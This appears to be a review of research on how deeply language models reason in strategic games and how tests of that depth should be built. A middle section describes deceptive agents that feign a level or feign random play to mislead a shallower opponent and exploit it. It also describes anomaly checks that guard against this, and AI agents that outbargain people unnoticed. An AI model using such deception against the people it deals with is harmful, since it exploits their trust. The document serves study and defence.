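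| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 18.7 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 33.5 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 7.5 | 13.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 6.6 | 0 |

Replacing words with synonyms was alone enough to move GPT-4o mini's guess from the level-2 number to the level-1 number and to halve Gemini's, though Claude's hardly changed. Across all 16 versions, the models mostly kept their order from shallowest to deepest reasoning, so a ranking of models carries over to new wording better than any one model's level does.

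The comparison with people can reverse in a different game. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models play the 11–20 game 1,000 times each between February and April 2024. GPT-3.5's requests were spread over all levels, but the more advanced models mostly asked for 20 or 19, which are the level-0 and level-1 choices. The most common request among Arad and Rubinstein's students was 17. Against those students, asking for 19 or 20 would have earned about 20 shekels, only slightly less than the 23 from the best request.

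GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also gave the same answers in the cycle version, although its new rule had led students to ask for 19 much more often. Telling the largest models to think step by step or take a deep breath had very little effect, but GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in Chinese than in English. Gao and colleagues came close to the human distribution only by fine-tuning GPT-4o on human results, and they believe the model then merely reproduced the data for this game.

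Results for reasoning models were mixed. Kader and Lee had their six models play the same game, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reached the level of the students. Both o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often requested 20 or picked what looked like random amounts. All six models had correctly answered questions about the rules and about best replies, so they could take one step of reasoning when asked, but most did not take several steps unprompted.

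Memory is one likely reason for the contrast between the games. When Gao and colleagues asked their models to recite the instructions of well-known experiments, the models did so perfectly for classic games that measure the same kind of reasoning, but couldn't do it for the 11–20 game. Results from the beauty contest at p = 4/3 also support this explanation. The steps there lead up to 100 instead of down to 0, and every reasoning model in Kader and Lee's table reasoned at least two fewer steps than in the familiar version. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had mostly read about contests in which the numbers go down.

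*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* generalizes this by treating a person's choice as the textbook solution plus a correction, which arises because people can't do the full calculation. A language model trained on the textbook can retrieve the solution without calculating, so its choice lacks the correction. In an unfamiliar game, the model has to calculate too, and should make errors that don't resemble people's.

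The account fits the p = 4/3 and 11–20 results, but models that choose 20 against people and 0 against AIs are doing more than repeating the equilibrium. The account can explain this by counting level-k as the textbook solution wherever equilibrium is implausible, but that also makes it harder to refute. One of its proposed tests is to reword a game at least five times and check whose deviations stay stable, with the prediction that people's will and retrieved answers won't. The available results cover only three wordings, across which Gemini behaves as predicted and Claude doesn't, and the test also requires people to play every wording.

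### Do models keep one level through a repeated game?

A model's guesses in a repeated beauty contest usually fall towards 0, as people's do. Kader and Lee had groups of 11 copies of the same model play ten rounds with feedback. All the models except Gemini 1.5 ended close to 0, and the reasoning models got there faster. At p = 4/3, the same models' guesses rose to 100, although most of them had shown no depth of reasoning there in a single round.

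But as in Nagel's repeated contests, falling guesses need not mean deeper reasoning. If every player guesses two thirds of the previous average, the guesses fall from 33.3 in the first round to 0.9 in the tenth, even though everyone takes only one step each round. When Lu measured depth from the previous round's average, the models stayed between 0 and 1.4 steps over six rounds, even as several models' guesses approached 0.

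A model's guesses still depend on what the other players do. Ten copies of PaLM kept guessing around 50 for five rounds, but when Lu replaced one with GPT-3.5, the other nine began guessing lower.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, makes the stronger claim that a model retrieves a level that suits the type of game and keeps it, without revising its beliefs as play goes on. The evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a one-shot beauty contest, each size concentrated its guesses on one or two numbers. The largest almost always guessed 44.4, which is two thirds of two thirds of 100. Raising the randomness setting spread the guesses out but didn't produce the mixture of levels found among people.

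In the repeated game, a public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds, and every token put into a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. Each contributed token benefits the group but leaves the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. People start by giving about half their tokens and then reduce their contributions by 0.91 tokens per round. Qwen models of every size instead increased their contributions slightly each round, on average. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, so it distinguished the two types of game. But even when the prompt announced the last round, it almost always gave its usual amount, whereas people give less.

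Teo's results are good evidence that these models don't reason backwards from the end of a game, but weaker evidence about levels. A player who cares only about tokens does best in any single round by giving nothing, whatever the others do, so every level from 1 upwards makes the same choice. Contributions may also have stayed flat because each group consisted of copies of one model with the same settings. A player willing to match the others would have seen them give about as much as it did, and had no reason to cut back. When Teo told the largest model the others' average contribution, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in that average, similar to people who cooperate if others do. A fairer test of whether models revise their beliefs would pair them with partners who change their behaviour partway through.

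Qwen 2.5 is also an old model family, and its largest model is small by current standards. Teo mentions another study in which larger models did stop cooperating in the last round.

### Models released in 2026

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) entered newer models in beauty contests against recorded human players from MobLab, an online platform for economics games. The fraction was again two thirds, and each model's score was the share of sessions it won.

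| | Sessions won |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% |
| Centaur | 4% |

Huang and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the task remains hard. How low the scores are depends on group size, because a player no better than the rest wins 17% of the time in a group of six and 6% in a group of sixteen. The differences between models are easier to interpret, since all the models faced the same 1,000 cases. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol won clearly less often than the older GPT-4.1, while the three best Claude and GLM models were too close to rank.

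Centaur, a Llama model that researchers trained on data from psychology experiments to choose as people do, ranked near the bottom. An AI that imitates people well will choose the numbers they choose, which are too high to win this game.

The newer GPT models' win rates don't show whether their losing guesses were too low or too high, so we can't conclude that these models lose because they reason too deeply. GPT-5, their predecessor, guessed about 21 against humans in Kim's experiment, which doesn't suggest overly deep reasoning. Tests that state or demonstrate the opponent's level, like the one Zhang and Sarkar gave to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other 2026 models, measure whether a model can reach a given depth, not which depth it picks unprompted. A designer who moves an AI to a newer model therefore has to collect its guesses again, with the prompt and the description of opponents that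 the AI will use, and compare them with the number that would have won.

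## What a deeper reasoner can take from a shallower one, and how to limit it

A best reply treats the other side's beliefs as fixed. In a repeated game, a player who knows how the other side learns can also choose actions that teach it something false, then profit from the mistake later. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates such players and tests a defence against them.

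### Teaching the other side something false

One of their games has two payoff tables. One table is chosen at random at the start and used for all 12 rounds. In each round, the row player picks top or bottom and the column player picks left, middle or right. Each number in the table is the amount the row player wins and the column player loses.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
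| Table 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Neither player sees any payoffs until the end. Suppose that the row player knows which table applies and the column player doesn't. (In the original game, the row player doesn't always know either.)

A level-1 row player expects the column player to choose at random. In table 1, top is then worth 2 on average and bottom 0.67, so he plays top. In table 2, he plays bottom. A level-2 column player understands this, so she can tell from his first move which table applies. If she sees top, she picks middle for the rest of the game and loses nothing more.

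A level-3 row player knows that she will draw this conclusion, so he plays bottom in table 1. She concludes that table 2 applies and picks left, expecting to lose nothing, but she loses 4 points in every remaining round. He loses about 1.3 points in the first round by making the false move and gains 44 points over the other eleven.

The column player can't detect the trick, because she considers only two explanations for his moves. An honest player would never play bottom in table 1 and would always play it in table 2, so once she sees bottom, Bayes' rule makes her certain of table 2. To suspect a trick, she would have to consider that he is thinking about what she will conclude from his moves, but a level-2 player assumes that the other side is level-1. More rounds don't help her, since she expects him to keep playing bottom.

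A level-4 column player expects the trick. She picks right in every round and wins 2 points each time. These are the row player's total winnings over the 12 rounds:

| | Level-2 column player | Level-4 column player |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 row player | 2 | 24 |
| Level-3 row player | 44.7 | −24 |

Deeper reasoning therefore helps only if the player is right about the other player. The level-4 column player loses 24 points to an honest row player, 22 more than the trusting column player does. She does better on average than the trusting player only if more than 24% of row players are deceptive.

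In the simulations by Alon and colleagues, the deceptive row player outscored the trusting column player by about 7 points a round, out of a possible 8.

### Rock-paper-scissors against predictable programs

Those players were simulated, but *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared how well real people and language models exploit a predictable opponent. The data on 411 people came from *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), and four language models played under similar conditions. Most people played one 300-round game against one of 15 programs, while each model played 20 games of the same length against every program.

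In 90% of rounds, seven of the programs follow a fixed rule, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move. The other eight count patterns in the opponent's moves and play whatever beats the most likely next one. A player who works out the rule can win most rounds against either kind, while random play wins a third.

| | Win rate against the second- and third-hardest fixed programs | Win rate against the two hardest counting programs |
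|---|---|---|
| People | About a third | Below a third |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 | Above a third | Slightly above a third |
| GPT OSS 120B | About a third | Below a third |

The three stronger models also won more often than people overall. People eventually reached similar win rates against the fixed programs, but took longer. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller model, won less often as the game went on.

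To find out why, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes and improves programs. It produced programs that predict each player's next move, and the researchers picked the simplest ones that predicted nearly as well as the best. The program chosen for people counts how often the opponent has played each move, which requires three numbers. The programs for the two Gemini models also use the opponent's previous move, which requires nine numbers. The one for GPT 5.1 uses the previous two moves, which requires 27.

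All of these programs are level-1, because they treat the opponent as a set of habits, not as someone predicting them in return. The stronger models' advantage therefore seems to come from representing the opponent in more detail, not from more steps of reasoning. Memory may explain much of this advantage, since the models received a complete record of earlier rounds before every move, while people had to remember them.

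The models played only programs, so we can only infer that they could exploit people. The closest direct observation is in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021), in which 194 students each played 300 rounds against one of eight counting programs. The three most complex programs, which keep 27 counts each, beat the students on average. Of the two most successful, one held all but 4 of its 20 opponents below breaking even, and the other all but 4 of 26.

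One of those two programs counts what a student plays after each pair of previous moves, and so does the program fitted to GPT 5.1. If GPT 5.1 plays roughly this way, it could probably beat most students too.

### Bargaining with people

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had business students negotiate with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In one task, students sold a property to GPT-5 and negotiated only the price. Across 68 negotiations, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the joint gain from reaching a deal, and the students took the rest. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so part of its lead may come from the role.

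In some of these negotiations, GPT-5 also had instructions to reason more explicitly about the other side, by tracking what the student wanted and planning each round. It took a somewhat larger share with these instructions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The second task was to negotiate a job offer with several terms, and the students had just received coaching on that kind of negotiation. They took 53.8% of the joint gain across 40 negotiations, which is not significantly different from half. The coaching may have helped, but the tasks differ in too many ways to tell.

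*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), an earlier experiment, found no advantage for language models in a trading game with several players. People and GPT-4o both achieved 54% to 69% of the highest possible total gain, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45%. Both models are much older than GPT-5, and a group's total gain doesn't show how much each player took from the others.

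These experiments measured what each side earned, not how many steps it reasoned. They suggest that a capable AI can take more than half from trained people when only the price is at stake, but it may do so through patience, arithmetic or bluffing rather than deeper reasoning.

### A test for behaviour that fits no model

In the game with two payoff tables, the column player could protect herself without understanding the trick. If she picks the right-hand column, she never loses more than 2 points a round, whatever the row player does, while she can lose 4 with either the left or the middle column. But always picking the right-hand column loses her 22 extra points against an honest player, so she should do it only when something looks wrong. Alon and colleagues designed a test for when a player should make such a switch.

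They tested it mainly in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of 1 unit of money, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything.

The receiver considers three kinds of sender. One makes random offers. Another insists on keeping at least a tenth of the money, and the third at least half. These last two start with offers near 0 and raise them after a refusal, so the receiver can get more money by refusing low offers. A random sender's next offer doesn't depend on the receiver's answer, so the receiver accepts whatever that sender offers.

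A deeper sender can exploit this by posing as random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which convinces the receiver that it is random, and then offers very little. The low offers don't reveal the pretense, because a random sender is as likely to offer 0.1 as any other amount. In the simulations, this sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected it to.

The defence adds two checks, which the receiver applies to each kind of sender it can imagine:

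- **Behaviour.** The receiver simulates many sequences of offers from that kind of sender and compresses each one with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. If the real sequence shrinks much more or much less than the simulated ones, it fails.
- **Earnings.** The receiver simulates how much it would have earned from that kind of sender so far. If its real total is far from the simulated totals, the sender fails.

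When players' moves don't depend on earlier rounds, a simpler behaviour check is enough. It compares how often each action has occurred with how often the model predicts it:

|observed share − predicted share| ≤ δ × predicted share

Here δ (delta) sets how much deviation the check allows.

The receiver permanently rules out any kind of sender that fails either check. Once it has ruled out every kind, it refuses all offers for the rest of the game, which leaves both sides with nothing. In a zero-sum game, the player instead switches to the action with the best worst-case outcome.

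Suppose the receiver has accepted six offers from a sender it believes is random. Those offers should total about 3. At one setting that Alon and colleagues used, the earnings check accepts only totals from about 2.6 to 3.4, the 30th to 70th percentiles of the simulated totals. A deceptive sender who wants to keep playing must therefore hand over at least 2.6 and vary its offers enough to pass the behaviour check.

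The deceptive sender knew exactly how the test worked. It still posed as random, but it made more varied offers and could no longer make only low ones. The ratio of its earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

False alarms are a serious problem. A genuinely random sender's total after six rounds lies outside the range from 2.6 to 3.4 more than half the time, so at this setting the receiver would often refuse all further offers from a sender who was not deceiving it. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings and found that strict ones ended games with random senders needlessly. No combination was best against every sender. Some combinations also cut the receiver's earnings from a deceptive sender by more than half compared with no defence, so a more equal split can still leave the shallower side poorer.

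The other side can also set off the alarm innocently, by making careless errors, reasoning at a lower level than the player expects, or being unusually generous. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a degree of confidence, which would let the player respond more mildly to weak evidence.

The test also can't detect a perfect imitation. In the game with two payoff tables, a deceptive row player who always plays bottom in table 1 behaves exactly like an honest one in table 2. The column player sees no payoffs until the end, so she can't check her earnings during the game. The defence works best when she can see her earnings as she plays.

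### When the AI is the shallower side

An AI can also lose to a deeper reasoner. In Brockbank and Vul's experiment, the two simplest programs kept only three counts each, and most students beat them (17 of 21 and 22 of 26). To win so consistently, the students had to anticipate how the program would respond to their own habits, which is one step further than the program reasoned. An AI that always gives the best reply to a simple prediction can be beaten the same way.

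An AI may also wrongly think it is the deeper player. Alon and colleagues tested their defence in this situation by having a level-3 row player try to deceive a level-4 column player. Without the defence, he loses 2 points a round and attributes her choices to noise. With it, he notices that she isn't behaving like a level-2 player and switches to top in table 1, where the worst he can get is 0 instead of −2. She responds by picking middle, and both get 0, so the defence stops his losses and also makes him play honestly.

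When AIs trade for people, the person with the weaker AI bears the loss. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a week-long office market in December 2025 in which Claude agents, each with $100 to spend, bought and sold belongings on behalf of employees. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that the company ran four versions of the market at once, two with only Claude Opus 4.5 and two with a random mix of Opus 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5. The stronger model got better prices, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the people with weaker agents didn't notice they were losing out.

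*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) likewise found that users of less capable agents lost significant amounts of money to stronger agents in simulated consumer deals. These models differ in much more than reasoning depth, so neither result shows that an extra step of reasoning was the cause.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two remedies others have proposed. One is to provide baseline services, and the other is to give agents credentials so that they deal only with agents of similar capability. According to the paper, neither is likely to solve the problem easily.

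### Which limits have evidence behind them

Alon and colleagues tested protective policies only in simulation, where the deceiver knew about the threat and believed it. An AI may not believe a person who threatens to walk away, and the person may not want to follow through. Walking away also does more harm in a negotiation that both sides need than in a game worth a few points.

Equilibrium play guarantees a minimum in zero-sum games and needs no detection. But in rock-paper-scissors it requires choosing at random, which people do badly without help. The forum post *Rock Paper Scissors Is Not Solved in Practice* recommends using an outside source of randomness. Training may also help. Brockbank and Vul describe an earlier experiment in which people got repeated feedback on their attempts to be random, and eventually produced sequences that were indistinguishable from a computer's by the same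 measures.

The most direct way to limit a deeper-reasoning AI is to cap its depth. In the game with two payoff tables, holding the row player to level-1 would cut the trusting column player's loss from 44.7 points to 2. None of these studies tested such a cap with people, and the rock-paper-scissors results suggest that it would often fail, because the programs that beat most students were only level-1. To protect people from such programs, a designer would have to limit how much the AI records about a person's habits or how it uses those records.

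The evidence that it helps to tell people what strategy they face is indirect. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, gave a language-model agent descriptions of its opponents' strategies in rock-paper-scissors. The agent then won more than 80% of rounds against six of seven programs, which suggests that the main difficulty is working out what the opponent is doing. But a person who knows that a program is tracking how often she plays each move after each pair of earlier moves still has to break the pattern, and she may not be able to remember enough to do so.

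A notice that the opponent is an AI would tell a student less than a description of its strategy, and people respond to such a notice according to what they already believe about AI. Brockbank and Vul propose a more informative test, in which the program's strategy stays on the screen throughout the game. If students still lost, a disclosure rule would not be enough to protect them, and they would need a tool that chooses random moves for them or a limit on the program.

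## Testing whether an AI uses the right depth

An AI can use the wrong depth because it can't reason far enough, because it misjudges how far the other side reasons, or because it predicts the other side correctly but doesn't act on the prediction. Many tests combine these failures into one score, so a designer who sees a low score can't tell whether to use a stronger model, give the AI better information about its opponents, or change how it picks an action.

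A model can be good at one of these abilities and poor at another. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that reasoning models could solve for the equilibrium in clear-cut games but struggled when they had to infer what an opponent was thinking. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models inferred an opponent's strategy about equally well whether the two actions were called A and B or Z and Y, but their own choices leaned towards the letter A. Writing the models' beliefs about the opponent into the prompt removed much of this bias.

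### Why famous games are poor tests

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), Zhang and Sarkar point out that tests based on named games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, use equilibria that appear thousands of times in training text. They cite experiments in which models did far worse when researchers replaced named games with randomly generated payoffs. In other experiments they cite, models kept playing the familiar strategy after a change in the payoffs had moved the equilibrium.

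New payoffs don't help distinguish two levels of reasoning if both still lead to the same action. In the negotiation game that Zhang and Sarkar criticize, for example, a level-2 player makes the same claim as a level-0 player.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same weakness. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so players at every level from 1 upwards defect.

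Both games fail Zhang and Sarkar's condition that every level must lead to a different action. If a(0) is the level-0 action and a(k) is the best reply to a(k−1), a game can measure depth up to K only if

a(j) ≠ a(k) for all levels 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K

A game with a limited number of actions must eventually repeat one, so K is always finite.

### A game with ten distinguishable levels

Their new game, Ring 11–20, seats five players in a circle. Each picks a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that many points. A player gets 10 extra points for picking a number exactly 3 below the left neighbour's, and 3 extra for picking one exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. A level-k player expects both neighbours to be level k−1.

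| Level | Number expected from both neighbours | Best number | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | – |
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 27 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 25 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 22 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 26 |
| 9 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| 10 | 13 | 20 | 23 |

The sequence rises from 11 to 18 at level 4. If both neighbours pick 11, going 3 lower gives 8 + 10 = 18 points, picking 20 gives 20, and picking 18 gives 18 + 3 = 21, so 18 is best. Levels 0 to 9 all have different numbers, and level 10 returns to 20.

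In the ordinary 11–20 game, a model that has worked out 19 can reach any level by repeatedly subtracting 1. The upward jumps in the ring expose this kind of shortcut, because a model that keeps subtracting 3 gets 20, 17, 14, 11 and then 8, which doesn't correspond to any level.

Zhang and Sarkar also adapted three known games:

- In a modified 11–20 game, players request 50 to 70 points. Requesting exactly 2 less than the other player earns 24 extra, and exactly 1 less earns 8. The levels go 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50.
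- In an auction for a prize of 12, players bid 0 to 10 and pay their bids even if they lose. A tie splits the prize. The levels bid 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10.
- In the Nash demand game, players each demand 1 to 20 from a prize of 20. If the demands fit within the prize, both players get what they asked for. If not, the lower demand receives 80% of its amount and the higher one nothing. The levels go from 20 down to 11 in steps of one, and level 10 demands 9.

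### Four models at ten depths

Four models played these games against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct reply was at levels 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves, which it could look up. The table gives the share of moves that Zhang and Sarkar counted as correct. Its last column shows results for the clearest of three sets of past moves.

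| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, told the level | Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, told the level | All four models, from past moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49% | 88.5–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Auction | 54% | 87.5–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand | 49% | 83.5–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

When told the level, three of the models could usually reason to the required depth, although Gemma did worse at levels 9 and 10. Sonnet was within one level of the correct answer in 91% to 100% of trials, and beyond level 4 it was usually exactly one level short. It worked out each best reply correctly but stopped one reply too early, so it responded as if the opponent were one level lower than the prompt had stated.

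The drop coincides with a change in the prompt, which described opponents at levels 0 to 3 in words, such as "a basic strategic thinker", but gave only the number from level 4 up. Sonnet may have misread the numbers rather than reached the limit of its reasoning depth, and this design can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Being one level short sounds like a near miss, but it can be expensive. These are the payoffs against a level-5 opponent:

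| | Opponent's move | Correct reply | Points | One level short | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 60 | 58 | 82 | 60 | 60 |
| Auction | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Nash demand | 15 | 14 | 11.2 | 15 | 0 |
| Ring 11–20 | 15 | 12 | 22 | 15 | 15 |

In the modified 11–20 game, a player who ignored the opponent and requested 70 would earn 10 points more than one who reasoned one level too few. A test that gives credit for being "within one level" doesn't show this difference.

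### When the correct answer isn't the best reply

Much of the apparent failure to read opponents, shown by the low scores in the last column of the results table, is due to the marking. Zhang and Sarkar counted only the best reply to the move that defines the opponent's level as correct, even though the past moves contained noise, as real moves would.

In the Nash demand game, a level-1 opponent demands 19 in 41% of cases, 18 in 24%, 17 in 14%, 16 in 8%, and less in the rest. The reply marked correct is 18, which earns 14.4 points if the opponent demands 19 but usually nothing otherwise, for an average of 5.9. A demand of 15 averages 10.5 because it is below most of the opponent's demands, but it is marked as an error, three levels too deep.

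We can work out how often a player who knew the opponent's exact probabilities, and always made the most profitable move, would have received a mark for a correct answer:

| | Player who maximizes earnings | The four models |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 80% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Auction | 10% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand | 0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 44% | 55–66% |

In the auction, a player who maximized earnings would also be within one level in 90% of cases, compared with 77.5% to 89.5% for the models. Good play could therefore have produced the scores in the first three games, but those scores don't prove that the models played well, since several kinds of wrong move would also score near zero in the Nash demand game. In the ring, the models matched the marked answer more often than a player who maximized earnings would have, so they probably replied to the most common move even when a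 safer number would have earned more.

The same problem affects the two most striking errors that Zhang and Sarkar report. Against a level-0 opponent, the models identified the opponent correctly but went several levels too deep. However, these opponents moved at random. In the auction, raising a bid by 1 against random bids adds 12/11 of a point to the expected prize, so a higher bid always earns more on average. A bid of 10 averages 1.45 points, while the bid of 1 marked as correct averages 0.64. Against a level-9 opponent in the modified 11–20 game, models were supposed to request 50 but requested 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Requesting 50 against those noisy opponents averages 68.3 points, while requesting 70 guarantees 70.

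Zhang and Sarkar warn that level 1 results cannot be compared between the two conditions. To find out whether the models misread their opponents, someone would have to rescore every move by what it earned on average.

### Measures that turn choices into a level

Other researchers start with the choices and estimate the level that fits them best. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) had six language models play each other for 30 rounds in 15 games, four of them classic games and 11 with random payoffs. The models' average levels ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 under a level-k model and from 0.44 to 1.25 under a cognitive hierarchy. Llama 3.1 70B came first under the level-k model but a distant third under the cognitive hierarchy, so the ranking depends partly on the formula used.

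They allowed levels 0 to 3 because adding more barely improved the fit. That is weak evidence that the models reasoned no deeper, since in a game with two or three actions, higher levels soon lead to the same actions as lower ones. All six models' levels rose when they could see earlier rounds, though they may have been learning their opponents' habits instead of reasoning more deeply.

Each model's level also changed little from one opponent to another, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the measure is reliable. The models had no record of earlier rounds, so they had no reason to treat opponents differently. An AI that has such a record and still plays at the same level against everybody may be failing to adapt.

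*Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimated τ, the average number of reasoning steps, for 22 models in 13 games. Its formula also makes deeper players less noisy, with precision λ = γ · k, where k is a player's number of steps and γ is a setting fitted to each game. OpenAI's o1 had a τ of 4.74 in a competitive game and 0.07 in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

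Such a wide range is hard to interpret as a change in depth. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all levels above 0 defect, so τ can rise only because a model defects more often. A model that cooperated every time would get a τ of 0, the same as one that tossed a coin, because the formula never predicts cooperation more than half the time. Six models have a τ of exactly 4.225 in a game where the players don't know which of two payoff tables applies, but one action is better in both tables whatever the other player does. A model could therefore get that high score without thinking about the other player at all.

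An AI's depth of reasoning can also be measured from its written explanations, but the result may differ from the depth its choices imply. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, counted the steps in models' explanations of their guesses in a two-player beauty contest. GPT-4o's guesses corresponded to 3.69 steps and its explanations to 2.27. The figures for GPT-4o mini were 2.92 and 2.57, so GPT-4o was the deeper reasoner by its guesses but the shallower one by its explanations. The guesses are the less trustworthy measure here, because in a two-player game a player at any level above 0 should choose 0.

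### Opponents whose depth the researchers control

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether players adapt. People and models played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against programs at levels 0, 1 and 2. For the models, the researchers renamed the moves J, Q and Z because models have a known bias in the ordinary version.

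GPT-5 earned more than people against all three programs, and its lead grew with the program's level. People earned slightly less against higher-level programs. Based on a fitted model of beliefs, GPT-5 appeared to usually play one level above its opponent, whatever the opponent's level, while people clearly did so only against level 0.

The earnings are stronger evidence than the estimated levels. Sohail and colleagues excluded 45% of rounds because the fitted model gave no level a probability above one half. Among the players they analysed, the share of rounds at the right level was only weakly related to earnings, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the AI models were given a record of the last ten rounds and people had to remember them.

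In a second game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's choice before each move raised its earnings from 14.2 to 22.4 per round, although its predictions were right less than half the time. Earnings alone therefore don't show that an AI understands its opponent, so a test should also record the AI's predictions.

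### Why closeness to equilibrium is the wrong score

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has copies of a model play the beauty contest with each other and gives a higher score the closer their numbers are to the Nash equilibrium of 0. This makes some sense for identical copies, but the score is a misleading forecast of success with people. A model that always wrote 0 would get full marks, yet it would have missed the winning number among Nagel's players by more than 24.

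Comparing the two players' earnings doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which both players choose A or B. If both choose A, each loses 8. If both choose B, each gets 1. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 5 and the other gets 0. In equilibrium, each player chooses A a third of the time.

If the opponent chooses at random, B earns 0.5 on average and A loses 1.5, so B is the best reply. The equilibrium mixture loses 0.17. When the player chooses B, the random opponent earns 3. A score based on who earned more would therefore rank the random opponent first, and a score based on equilibrium would favor the mixture even though it loses points.

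The important quantities are how much the player could have earned against this opponent and how much of that she gave up, which is nothing if she chose B.

### A test procedure

A designer can start by generating new games with the same structure as the situation the AI will face, and checking by computer that each level, up to the deepest being tested, leads to a different action. Some of the games should have a sequence of levels that changes direction, as in the ring. It is also useful to include a few games in which all levels lead to the same action, because an AI that fails those has a problem other than depth.

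The tester then gives the AI each game in several forms. The prompt can give the opponent's exact move, which requires only one best reply, or the opponent's level, which requires the whole chain of best replies. It can show past moves from programs of different depths, including one that moves at random, or identify the opponent only as a person. In these last two forms, before choosing its own move, the AI should predict how often the opponent will take each action. Some trials should omit the prediction, since asking for it can change the AI's choice.

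For the person-only form, the target is what real people choose in the same games, collected in the ways described earlier for new games. Let U(a) be the average payoff of action a against those people, and let r be the best reply to the AI's own prediction. If the AI chooses a and the best possible action is b, then

total loss = [U(b) − U(r)] + [U(r) − U(a)]

The first bracket is what the AI loses through a bad prediction. The second is what it loses by not acting on that prediction, and it can be negative if the AI ignores a bad prediction and happens to do better as a result.

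In an example with invented data, two players each request 40, 43, 46 or 49 points and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly 3 less than the other earns 30 extra points, so levels 0 to 3 request 49, 46, 43 and 40. Of the people tested, 20% request 49, 40% request 46, 30% request 43 and 10% request 40. A request of 43 averages 43 + 30 × 0.40 = 55 points. A request of 46 averages 52, and 40 and 49 both average 49.

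| | Predicted shares for 49, 46, 43 and 40 | Best reply to the prediction | Request | Lost through prediction | Lost through choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 | 20%, 40%, 30%, 10% | 43 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| AI 2 | 10%, 20%, 60%, 10% | 40 | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| AI 3 | 20%, 40%, 30%, 10% | 43 | 49 | 0 | 6 |
| AI 4 | 70%, 20%, 10%, 0% | 46 | 46 | 3 | 0 |

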